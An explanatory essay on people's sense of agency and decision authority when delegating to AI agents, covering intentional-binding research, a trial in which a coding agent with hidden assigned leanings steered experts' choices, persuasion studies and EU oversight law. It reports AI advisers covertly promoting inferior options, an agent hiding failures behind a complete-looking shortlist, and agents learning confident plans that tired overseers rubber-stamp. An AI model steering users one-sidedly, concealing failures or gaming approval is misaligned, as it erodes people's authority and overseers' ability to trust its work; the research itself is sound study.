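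Limerick and colleagues describe two levels of the sense of agency. The feeling of agency is immediate and usually goes unnoticed, so people who flip a switch don't wonder who turned on the light. The judgment of agency is a conscious conclusion about who or what caused an event. Someone who presses a lift button just as the doors open may feel that the press opened them, then see a person inside holding the doors and conclude that the press didn't open them.

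Conscious reports of control can also be wrong. In a 2004 study by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter standing behind them reached through its sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard each movement announced in advance.

### Measuring agency in milliseconds

In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported the effect that the time-based method relies on. Participants watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds and said where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. When their key press produced the tone a quarter of a second later, they judged the press to be later, and the tone earlier, than when either happened alone. Haggard called this apparent narrowing of the gap between an action and its effect intentional binding. *Evaluating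 the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* recounts that the movement and the tone seemed further apart instead when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's finger move.

Many later studies skip the clock and ask people to estimate the interval. Suppose a participant presses a key, a tone follows 400 milliseconds later, and she estimates the gap at 310. That is 90 milliseconds too short, but people misjudge short intervals for all sorts of reasons, so the error alone doesn't measure agency. The experimenter therefore also runs trials in which he pushes her finger down on the key. The tone again follows after 400 milliseconds, and this time she says 370. Her score is the difference between the two estimates:

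binding = active estimate − passive estimate = 310 − 370 = −60 milliseconds

A more negative score means stronger binding. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, criticise researchers who treat the raw error as binding or leave passive trials out of the key comparison. Leaving them out could mislead a designer comparing two interfaces. If a second interface lowered the participant's estimates to 280 milliseconds for active presses and 340 for passive ones, every interval would seem 30 milliseconds shorter, but the binding score would still be −60.

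The scores are also noisy, so researchers have to average them over many trials. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that binding therefore can't show how somebody felt about a particular action. Averages can mislead about individuals as well. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another had an average shift in the wrong direction for either the action or its outcome.

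### Four levels of automation

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used time estimates to study automation. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, the system always detected the conflict. The rest of the work depended on the level of automation:

- Level 1: the participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
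- Level 2: the system chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it.
- Level 3: the system chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- Level 4: the system did everything, and the participant watched.

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. It appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated this delay. After each block of nine trials, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With each step up in automation, the delay estimates got longer and the ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues interpret the longer estimates as weaker binding.

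Level 3 most resembles tapping "approve" on an insurance plan. Participants made the same button press as at level 1 and waited just as long for the message, but they estimated the wait as longer and gave lower ratings. What they had done before the press seems to have affected how they experienced its result.

The two measures agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84 within participants. But each correlation came from only four pairs of numbers, and two measures that both change steadily with automation will usually correlate strongly even if they have different causes. The time estimates also didn't differ reliably between automation levels at the 0.75-second delay, although binding experiments with simple key presses typically use delays of that length or shorter.

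### When help increases the sense of agency

Other studies have not found such a steady fall. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by David Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Binding persisted with mild help but not with medium or high help, even though the computer was carrying out what the person intended. In another experiment, by Kumar and Srinivasan, binding weakened with more automation when people missed their target, but this pattern didn't hold when they hit it.

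Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, studied continuous control. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar, and the computer shrank their errors without telling them. At 90% automation, an error of 100 pixels appeared as 10. In the first experiment, 30 people felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. Their sense of control fell below the level with no automation only at full automation, when the cursor followed the bar perfectly whatever they did. In the second experiment, another 30 people rated their control significantly lower at 95% automation than with none, but not at 80%, 85% or 90%.

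Better results apparently made up for a smaller contribution, much as frequent success made people overestimate their control over the green light. Ueda and colleagues suggest that leaving operators a small contribution may be enough to preserve their sense of agency. That would help designers who want people to feel comfortable, but it would also make the feeling an unreliable check on actual control, because people could lose most of their control without noticing.

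Both the timing and the amount of help can affect how much agency people feel. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, users generally reported more agency when the machine waited longer before correcting a slipping grip. Their sense of agency may have peaked at a delay of 400 or 500 milliseconds, but it was lower with every version of the help than with no help.

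In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), the 34 participants analysed had to avoid a moving cloud of dots by pressing a left or right key, and on some trials a computer dictated the key. Participants underestimated the delay between the press and a sound by 159 milliseconds on average with the least reliable computer and 127 with the most reliable. When the computer didn't show how confident it was, they underestimated the delay by 156 milliseconds when it dictated the key and 121 when they chose. Taken at face value, this second comparison means that people, surprisingly, felt more agency when the computer dictated the key than when they chose it themselves.

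Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that an unreliable system makes people put more mental effort into the task, and that binding reflects this effort. They scored binding as the raw error, without passive trials for comparison, so other influences on time perception may have contributed. Participants still preferred the reliable computer, rating its usefulness at 67 on average, against 45 for the least reliable one. A company that redesigned its agent to maximise binding might therefore make the agent worse.

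### Giving instructions to a computer

A person who delegates to a computer gives an instruction, and the computer acts on it. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied this situation in two online experiments, reported in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*.

The analysis of the first experiment included 35 of the 36 people recruited. Pressing a key produced a beep, then a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. In half the trials, participants gave a specific instruction by pressing an arrow key, and the voice repeated the direction they had picked. In the other half, they gave a general instruction by pressing the spacebar, and the computer picked a direction at random. On each of the 120 trials, participants estimated how long one of the gaps between these events lasted.

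The second experiment had 50 participants, and the analysis included 47 of them. A ghost replaced the square and won or lost ten points depending on which way it moved. There was no beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. Participants also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the ghost's movement.

Longer gaps produced larger underestimates, so Didion and colleagues adjusted the errors for the length of the gap and tested whether they differed from zero:

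| Gap | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (35 people)** | |
| Key press to beep | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Beep to voice | No significant difference (p = 0.33) |
| Voice to square moving | Longer (p = 0.005) |
| **Experiment 2 (47 people)** | |
| Key press to voice | 42 milliseconds shorter (p = 0.006) |
| Voice to ghost moving | 31 milliseconds longer, not significant (p = 0.059) |

In both experiments, the estimates differed clearly between gaps (F(2, 68) = 28.28 and F(1, 46) = 74.55, both p < 0.001) but not detectably between specific and general instructions (p = 0.87 and p = 0.32).

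Participants mostly said they had caused the ghost's movement when they had picked the direction and won points, and mostly said they hadn't when the computer picked, even if the ghost won. A chi-square test found a significant difference between the conditions, although the paper doesn't report the chi-square value. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's first action but not the final outcome, yet judge that they caused the outcome when it is meaningful and their instruction was specific. They recommend making people stop and think about their responsibility when they give instructions.

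The result for judgments is more useful for delegation. Pressing the spacebar made the ghost move but didn't influence its direction, and participants didn't claim to have caused the movement. An insurance buyer might similarly distinguish causing a purchase from choosing the plan. However, the computer always obeyed specific instructions, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice an agent that ignored their instructions and got the right result by luck. It also can't show that meaning affected these judgments, because participants in the first experiment, where the movement had no consequences, never rated whether they had caused it.

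The evidence about feelings is weaker. In the first experiment, the gap before the computer spoke showed no binding, so only the second experiment supports a feeling of agency over the computer's first action. Neither experiment had passive trials for comparison. Comparing the adjusted errors with zero doesn't make up for this, because errors left over from an ordinary regression average zero across all the trials in it. If people's estimates for one gap come out too short, those for another must come out too long. Didion and colleagues say that the unadjusted errors followed a similar pattern, but those also lack a passive comparison. The gap after the key press did seem shorter to participants, relative to its length, than the gap after the voice. But they never estimated the whole interval from their own action, the key press, to the outcome, the movement.

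### Intention or causation

*Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (2013) described a scientific consensus that binding was a robust measure of the sense of agency. Researchers now disagree about whether it measures agency at all. The main objection is that two events may seem closer together in time whenever people believe that one caused the other, even if nobody acted.

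In 2012, Buehner reported in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* that mechanical causes, like intentional actions, produce binding. An earlier virtual-reality experiment by Kong and colleagues also supports the objection. Participants pressed a button to light a bulb, had the experimenter press their finger down on the button, or watched an unlit bulb appear and then light up. Both kinds of press produced binding compared with watching, but active presses produced no more binding than passive ones.

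In Haggard's experiment, involuntary movements triggered by magnetic pulses didn't produce binding, which suggests that intention matters. But *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that this result also fits the causal explanation. People whose finger suddenly twitches may not think of the twitch as the cause of the tone.

The best evidence that intention contributes to binding comes from *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024), which tried to replicate a 2019 study by Suzuki and colleagues. In that study, watching a virtual hand press a button produced as much binding as pressing it oneself. In the replication's three experiments, with 26 people each, time estimates were 64, 36 and 32 milliseconds shorter when participants pressed the button themselves. *The Power of Suggestion* also reports weaker binding when a posthypnotic suggestion made people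 experience their own actions as involuntary.

Predictability may explain some of the conflict. People who press a button themselves know when it will go down, while people watching a virtual hand have to guess. When Kong and colleagues used a cue to make the events similarly predictable, active presses had no advantage. Wiesing and Zimmermann's third experiment replayed each participant's own recorded movements, which should have made the timing easier to predict, though probably not as easy as when participants acted themselves. Intention may well contribute to binding, but stronger binding does not by itself show that people feel more agency.

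### An agent that takes three hours

Binding is hard to apply to long delays, such as when a buyer instructs an AI insurance agent at noon and it buys a plan at three. *Common Intentional Binding Effects across Diverse Sensory Modalities in Touch-free Voluntary Actions* found binding when the outcome came after 250 milliseconds, but not after 550 or 850. Berberian and colleagues found effects of automation at delays of up to 2.25 seconds, still far short of three hours. Over a wait that long, boredom or something else could easily throw off the buyer's estimate by ten minutes, which would hide a difference of 60 milliseconds. Limerick and colleagues recommend binding for quick interactions but expect it to be less useful for longer tasks.

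A researcher could instead measure the gap between tapping "approve" and seeing the confirmation. That gap is short enough, but the score would depend partly on how quickly the screen responds. Cutting the delay from 850 to 250 milliseconds might strengthen binding without giving the buyer any more influence over the plan. Binding may also work differently with machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding tracked the sense of agency when two people acted together but not when a person acted with a computer.

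Binding is better suited to comparing physical controls that respond within a fraction of a second. For example, Coyle and colleagues found stronger binding when people tapped their own arm than when they pressed a key. A designer could compare two levels of pointer assistance in the same way, using many trials and a passive condition for each level. The result would be one piece of evidence about how the controls feel on average, but it wouldn't justify telling a regulator that a particular customer felt in control, let alone that the customer had decided anything.

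For a delegated task, it makes more sense to ask people what they think they caused and compare their answers with what their instructions changed. A buyer might say, "I got us the low deductible, and the agent picked the hospitals." If the agent ignores requests about deductibles, the buyer didn't cause the low deductible, however strongly they feel that they did.

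## When a person really decides

A buyer who correctly says "I got us the low deductible" knows what their request caused. They may still not have decided much, for instance if they asked for a low deductible only because the agent had just recommended one. Deciding takes decision authority, the power to settle a choice by one's own judgment. A buyer has it when five conditions hold:

1. They have real alternatives. This fails if the agent offers three plans that all leave out the one hospital the buyer cares about, when other plans include it.
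2. They have the relevant information. This fails if the screen shows the monthly premium but not that the buyer's doctor is outside the plan's network.
3. They have the ability and the time to judge. This fails if the buyer doesn't know what a deductible is, or if the agent sends the terms of five plans twenty minutes before enrollment closes.
4. Their choice takes effect. This fails if the buyer picks the second plan and the agent buys the first because the second insurer's payment page wouldn't load.
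5. The result would have been different if their values had been different. This fails if the agent can talk every buyer into the same plan, whether they fear large bills or want a low monthly price.

None of this guarantees a good result. People with full authority over a choice can make a terrible one, even when an agent would have chosen well without giving them any say. The buyer doesn't have to inspect every plan. Someone who starts with "low deductible, keep my current doctor, under $500 a month" can meet all five conditions for those criteria if they understand what they are giving up and the agent does as they ask. They have decided what kind of plan to buy and delegated the choice among plans of that kind.

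The fifth condition uses ΔP, with the person's values in place of the action. Suppose 80 of 100 buyers who mainly fear large bills get a low deductible, compared with 30 of 100 who mainly want a low premium. Then ΔP = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If a persuasive agent talks 85 buyers in each group into a high deductible, only 15 in each get a low one and ΔP is zero, even though every buyer saw other plans and got the one they tapped.

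The condition applies only when the options involve a trade-off. If one plan is cheaper than the rest and better in every other respect, all buyers will pick it whatever they value, but they will still have made a decision.

A choice can also fit the person's values without being up to them. Suppose the company has set the agent to buy a high-deductible plan no matter what the buyer picks, and the buyer happens to pick that plan. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that people can be morally responsible for an action even if they couldn't have done otherwise. He may be right about responsibility, but the buyer still lacked authority over the decision, because authority is a power and the buyer had no power to get a low-deductible plan.

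### Fifty analysts and a coin

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, reported in October 2026 in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what, to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

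The job was to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then to recommend rolling it out or discontinuing it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% but hadn't said how to measure productivity. Along the way, the analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

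- Measure crop yield per hectare, or per dollar of operating cost.
- Compare how farms changed over time (difference-in-differences), or compare their levels and adjust for other differences between them.
- Assess the farms that had enrolled, or the full membership.
- Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

For each participant, coin flips determined which option the agent would favour on these four decisions and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned options, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. No participant suspected that the agent's views had been assigned, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) in the German trade publication KIberblick.

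On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Herdağdelen and colleagues had planned to estimate four effects of the agent's lean:

| What the lean affected | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | < 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
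| Abandoning a side one had already taken | 53 points | < 0.001 |

The 72 points are the ΔP of the coin flip. About 86% of participants chose an option when the agent favoured it, and about 14% chose it when the agent favoured the rival (0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72). If nobody picked an option just to be contrary, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option regardless, and half of those choices matched the coin by luck, which brings the total share of matching choices to 86%.

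Having an opinion gave participants only modest protection against the agent's influence. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. The agent's disagreement had a 53-point effect, which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed with them.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. It was 17 points (p = 0.069), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or large. But by that stage the analysts had an estimate that the earlier coin flips had shaped. Each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), which is enough to cross a threshold of 3–4%. The leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61%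 for always guessing the more common answer. That analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 72 points, but it suggests that a person who guards only the last step, as the insurance buyer does with the "approve" button, can leave most of the result to the agent.

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent in at least one answer.

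### How far the trial reaches

The trial had fifty participants, which is enough to detect a 72-point effect but too few to answer most finer questions. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a fair-sized benefit from experience. Nearly a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years or less.

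The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan beforehand stops researchers from seeing the data and then choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. No plausible choice of analysis would produce 72 points without a real effect, so the delay matters little for the main finding, but it is a reason to be more careful with results near the significance threshold.

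Unlike an ordinary agent, this one was told to take a side. But ordinary agents are not neutral either. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. The trial can't show how hard an agent without one would push, but it suggests that thousands of analysts using the same model might make the same judgment calls and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

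These findings all come from one task with made-up data, in a field that was new to the participants. People who have spent years thinking about farm productivity might have resisted more. Most people know their own lives well but know little about insurance, so an insurance buyer is more like the participants than like those experts.

Following the agent may also have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, with a median time of 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But the group without AI was only 11 recruits, so the percentages represent about 6 people out of 11 and 3 out of 50. Those 11 had also chosen not to use the agent, so they may have differed from the others already. Even if the whole difference is real, it doesn't bear on the four coin-flip decisions, which had no wrong answer.

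### Persuaded or going along

The obvious objection is that a person persuaded by a good argument keeps their authority. An analyst who hears a sound case for yield per hectare, finds it convincing and uses that measure has made a decision. People get most of their reasons from others, such as teachers, textbooks and colleagues. If so, the figures on repeated arguments are weaker evidence of lost authority, because people naturally repeat arguments that convinced them. The low number of participants who mentioned the agent is weaker evidence still, because they were justifying their choices, and people can do that without saying who thought of the reasons.

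But an equally good case existed for the other option. An analyst whose coin landed the other way heard the argument for yield per dollar and usually accepted it. The choice therefore depended on which argument the analyst happened to hear. A person who weighs reasons should be open to reasons on both sides, but these participants mostly heard one side. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it. It deceived nobody, but it left out information that many participants would have found persuasive.

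Taken too far, this reply would rule out ordinary decisions. A student's professor often determines which statistical methods the student uses for life, but it would be odd to conclude that the student never decides how to analyse anything. The participants could also have done otherwise. Nobody stopped them from asking for the opposing case, and they all knew enough statistics to realise there was one. Yet on 39% of the decisions they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. On most of the five conditions, then, they had a good deal of authority and let the agent use it. The fifth condition mostly failed, because if the coin settled 72% of the decisions, the analysts' own views could have settled at most 28%.

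A person with no preference between two options loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion, and most people would happily let an agent pick the font. These analysts may have had no preference between hectares and dollars as a measure of productivity, but that choice helped determine the recommendation, which they had a duty to care about.

Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know which participants were persuaded and which simply went along. Both count as deferral and produce the same notebook. Telling them apart would require showing people the opposing case afterwards. Someone who was persuaded should be able to answer it or explain what would change their mind, while someone who went along will probably switch again or have no answer. Turner, a data scientist, sets a similar standard for signing an analysis: being able to explain why the choices suit the question and how other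 choices might change the conclusion. If the agent's lean did lead people to recommend policies that contradicted their own estimates, that would suggest they went along, but the 23-point effect is too uncertain to settle it.

The trial also can't separate the influence of AI from the influence of whoever speaks first. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position. A confident colleague might have had the same effect, but the trial had no group with a human adviser for comparison. There is reason to expect AI to be more persuasive than a colleague, however. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster, and coached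 experts could match it once the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Someone who changes their mind after hearing many true statements for one side has responded to reasons, but they can tell little from the number of statements about how strong the other side's case was.

Persuasion is easier to criticise when one option is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people. One AI adviser was neutral, and two were secretly meant to promote inferior options. Preferences shifted towards those options by up to 38 percentage points in choices such as which fitness tracker to buy. Most participants still called these two advisers helpful, including 87% and 79% for the two versions in financial scenarios. Overreliance describes what happened to these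 people because they adopted a worse option, but the analysts adopted a defensible one, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would have found nothing to correct.

### Being able to judge

The analysts had passed a test on causal inference. Many people who delegate know much less about the task, which is often why they delegate it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at one large technology company think aloud while using the same AI agent on the same data-science task. They used a questionnaire to class eight of the professionals as experts in this kind of work and twelve as novices.

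The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions warned, so they had to make up a stand-in label. Suppose an agent labels everyone who attends few meetings as a leaver and then gives the model the number of meetings as an input. The model will "predict" leaving almost perfectly, because it is recovering the rule the agent used to create the labels. If someone only pasted in the instructions, the agent tended to make this mistake, called label leakage, and get an accuracy above 90%.

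Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had leakage in it, and none of the 11 noticed, including four experts. Only two participants in the study spotted or deliberately avoided the problem, both expert data scientists. The participants formally had the choice and could have told the agent to do it differently at any moment, but that authority is of little use to someone who can't see the problem.

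Ma and colleagues summarise the difference between the groups as "experts decide, novices approve". Experts more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and directed the method, while novices more often pasted in the whole brief and skimmed the result. When asked afterwards about what they had built, including where its labels came from, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. The gap is big, but individual scores varied so much that a standard test on these figures gives a p-value of around 0.1.

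Expertise didn't help people who didn't use it. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who gave the job to three subagents, looked at none of their intermediate work and ran out of time before the review. Careful reading didn't make up for missing knowledge either. One designer who kept reading the agent's output admitted, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Another designer asked the agent whether the notebook met all the requirements. The notebook was complete, but the designer understood none of what the researchers asked about.

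Even capable participants ran short of time. The seven who understood their work best completed 30% of their notebooks on average, against 76% for the other eleven (p = 0.015). One expert understood everything but finished only an eighth of the task. The company originally used this exercise in hiring and gave candidates several days, so the trade-off between understanding and completion might shrink with a longer deadline. Someone who has produced less also has less to explain, which accounts for part of the trade-off. Still, many people who delegate are short of time, and if an agent works faster than they can read, they have to choose between finishing the task and understanding the work.

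Novices also overestimated their involvement. On Shao and colleagues' five-level scale, which runs from an AI working alone to continuous human involvement, novices said they usually worked about one level more hands-on than they did in the study. Experts were about right on average. The participants were describing their normal jobs, so the unfamiliar task may explain some of the difference. People who trusted AI more were also more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), although their notebooks were no better.

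The study had 20 participants, one agent and one task, so it is better evidence of how judgment fails than of how often it does. Its participants also had to take responsibility for a technical method, which is harder than what an insurance buyer has to do. A buyer can leave the arithmetic to the agent and still judge whether a $7,000 bill would be harder to bear than an extra $80 a month. They need to understand the trade-off in terms they can compare with their own finances and health.

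### What the law asks for

European law has two well-known standards for human involvement, but neither was written for people who delegate tasks like shopping to an AI agent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the person a decision is about, such as someone whose insurance application a computer rejects. It gives that person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract, but in those cases the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

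Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the people who supervise high-risk AI. High-risk systems include those that assess risk and set prices for health insurance, but an agent isn't classed as high-risk just for helping a buyer compare plans. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to those in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act's latest consolidated text gives the current dates.

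Set against the five conditions, the two standards cover the power to intervene much better than the rest:

| Condition | GDPR Article 22 and official guidance | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Real alternatives | No requirement to show any | The overseer can reject the output but need not see other options |
| Relevant information | The reviewer should consider all the relevant information | The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
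| Ability and time | The reviewer needs competence | Article 26 adds competence, training and support |
| A choice that takes effect | The reviewer needs authority to change the decision | The overseer must be able to override, reverse or stop the system |
| Dependence on the person's values | No requirement | No requirement, but overseers should be aware that people over-rely on AI |

The word "solely" is the weak point of Article 22. Read literally, it lets a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm". Regulators have tried to close this gap. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes European guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision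 if a lender draws strongly on the score. The court focused on the step that settled the matter rather than the final click, and the coin flips also had most of their effect at that step.

Article 14 requires more, but the 50 analysts would have come close to satisfying it. They were trained, could interpret the output, and could override the agent at any time. Neither article sets a minimum time for review, so an insurance employee with the right training and full authority to overrule the system could be given two minutes for each application, and there would be little ground for complaint under either article.

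Green doubts that better wording would help. Of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and 7 asked for "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expects. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as really were. American judges often overrule risk-assessment software, but typically to detain people it would release. Explanations can increase people's trust in recommendations even when they are wrong. Green thinks the policies also make matters worse by reassuring the public about algorithms that aren't good enough to use.

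Much of this evidence is about whether human involvement improves outcomes rather than who decides. A judge who wrongly overrules the software has still decided. Green's evidence is a strong argument against using human review as quality control, but a weaker one against giving people authority over choices that depend on their own values, where they aren't correcting a prediction. One of Green's findings does count against authority, though, because people who see a risk score give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, often without realising it, so the tool changes what they base the decision on.

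The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, where a judge had seen a risk score before sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge said it would have been the same without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that if it can, a judge's assurance that it didn't is not enough of a safeguard. That assurance is also hard to verify. More than half of the analysts in the coin-flip trial would have said something similar about their recommendations.

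Green proposes moving the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before starting. This would put scrutiny on the officials who choose the system, set the reviewers' workload and decide what appears on their screens.

Otherwise the blame tends to fall on the person nearest the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its makers. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man based on a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the system blamed the people using it. Green notes that the chief had admitted the system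 was wrong 96% of the time.

An insurance buyer could end up in the same position. If the plan turns out not to cover their doctor, the company can produce a record that they tapped "approve" at 11:52 on the last night of enrollment. That record proves the buyer had a veto, but the company chose when to send the message and whether to mention the doctor, so it should answer for those parts of the decision.

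## When an AI system should act, ask or hand back

A company that builds an AI agent for insurance buyers also decides when the agent will stop. The agent can continue on its own, ask the buyer a question before continuing, or hand the task back for the buyer to finish. Some agents pause before every action, and others run a whole job unsupervised. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief on agents with conflicts of interest, points out that it matters whether the developer, the company deploying the agent, or the user chooses the level between these extremes. Research on automation suggests that people who only approve actions get worse at it, so an agent that asks too often can leave users with less say than one that asks rarely.

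### What watching does to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before AI agents existed. She observed that engineers automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, but after months of only monitoring, the same operator may overshoot, correct too far and set the process swinging. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

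Operators also need to know what the process is doing before they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine must act on very little information. Watching the machine all day doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Keeping a log doesn't either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

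People can lose their grasp of a situation when automation handles it for them, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. The loss of that grasp depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working things out and were only taking information in.

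*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a later experiment with 30 people, found that automating the execution of a task helped most while everything worked, but made it harder for people to recover when the automation failed. This is a problem for agent designers, because execution, such as filling in and submitting forms, is the part many people most want to hand over.

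Insurance buyers have less skill to lose than plant operators, because most were never experts and they practise at most once a year. Their bigger problem is not knowing what the agent has done. If the agent's payment fails on the last evening of enrollment, the buyer doesn't know which plans it rejected or why, and can't pick up where it stopped. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a machine that compensates smoothly for a fault also hides it. For example, an agent that can't load one insurer's website may drop that insurer's plans and still present a shortlist that looks complete.

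Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make all this worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while checking each step, foreseeing its consequences and following text that arrives faster than they can read it. If a company treats their approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept, which would make it harder to oversee.

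This is a position paper, and the feedback loop is a prediction. Some of the paper's evidence on lost skills comes from people who used AI to do work such as writing essays, not from people who supervised it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore make a stronger case that overseeing agents is hard than that it damages people's abilities.

### Weighing an interruption

If people can't watch everything, an agent has to choose when to involve them. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) treated this choice as a calculation of benefits and drawbacks. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scanned each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

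Each response is worth something different depending on whether the user wants the help. If p is the probability that they do, and u is the value of each result on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

expected value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The same formula gives the expected value of asking and of doing nothing, and the program picks the highest. For example, suppose the values are these:

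| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Ask** | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Do nothing** | 0.4 | 0.9 |

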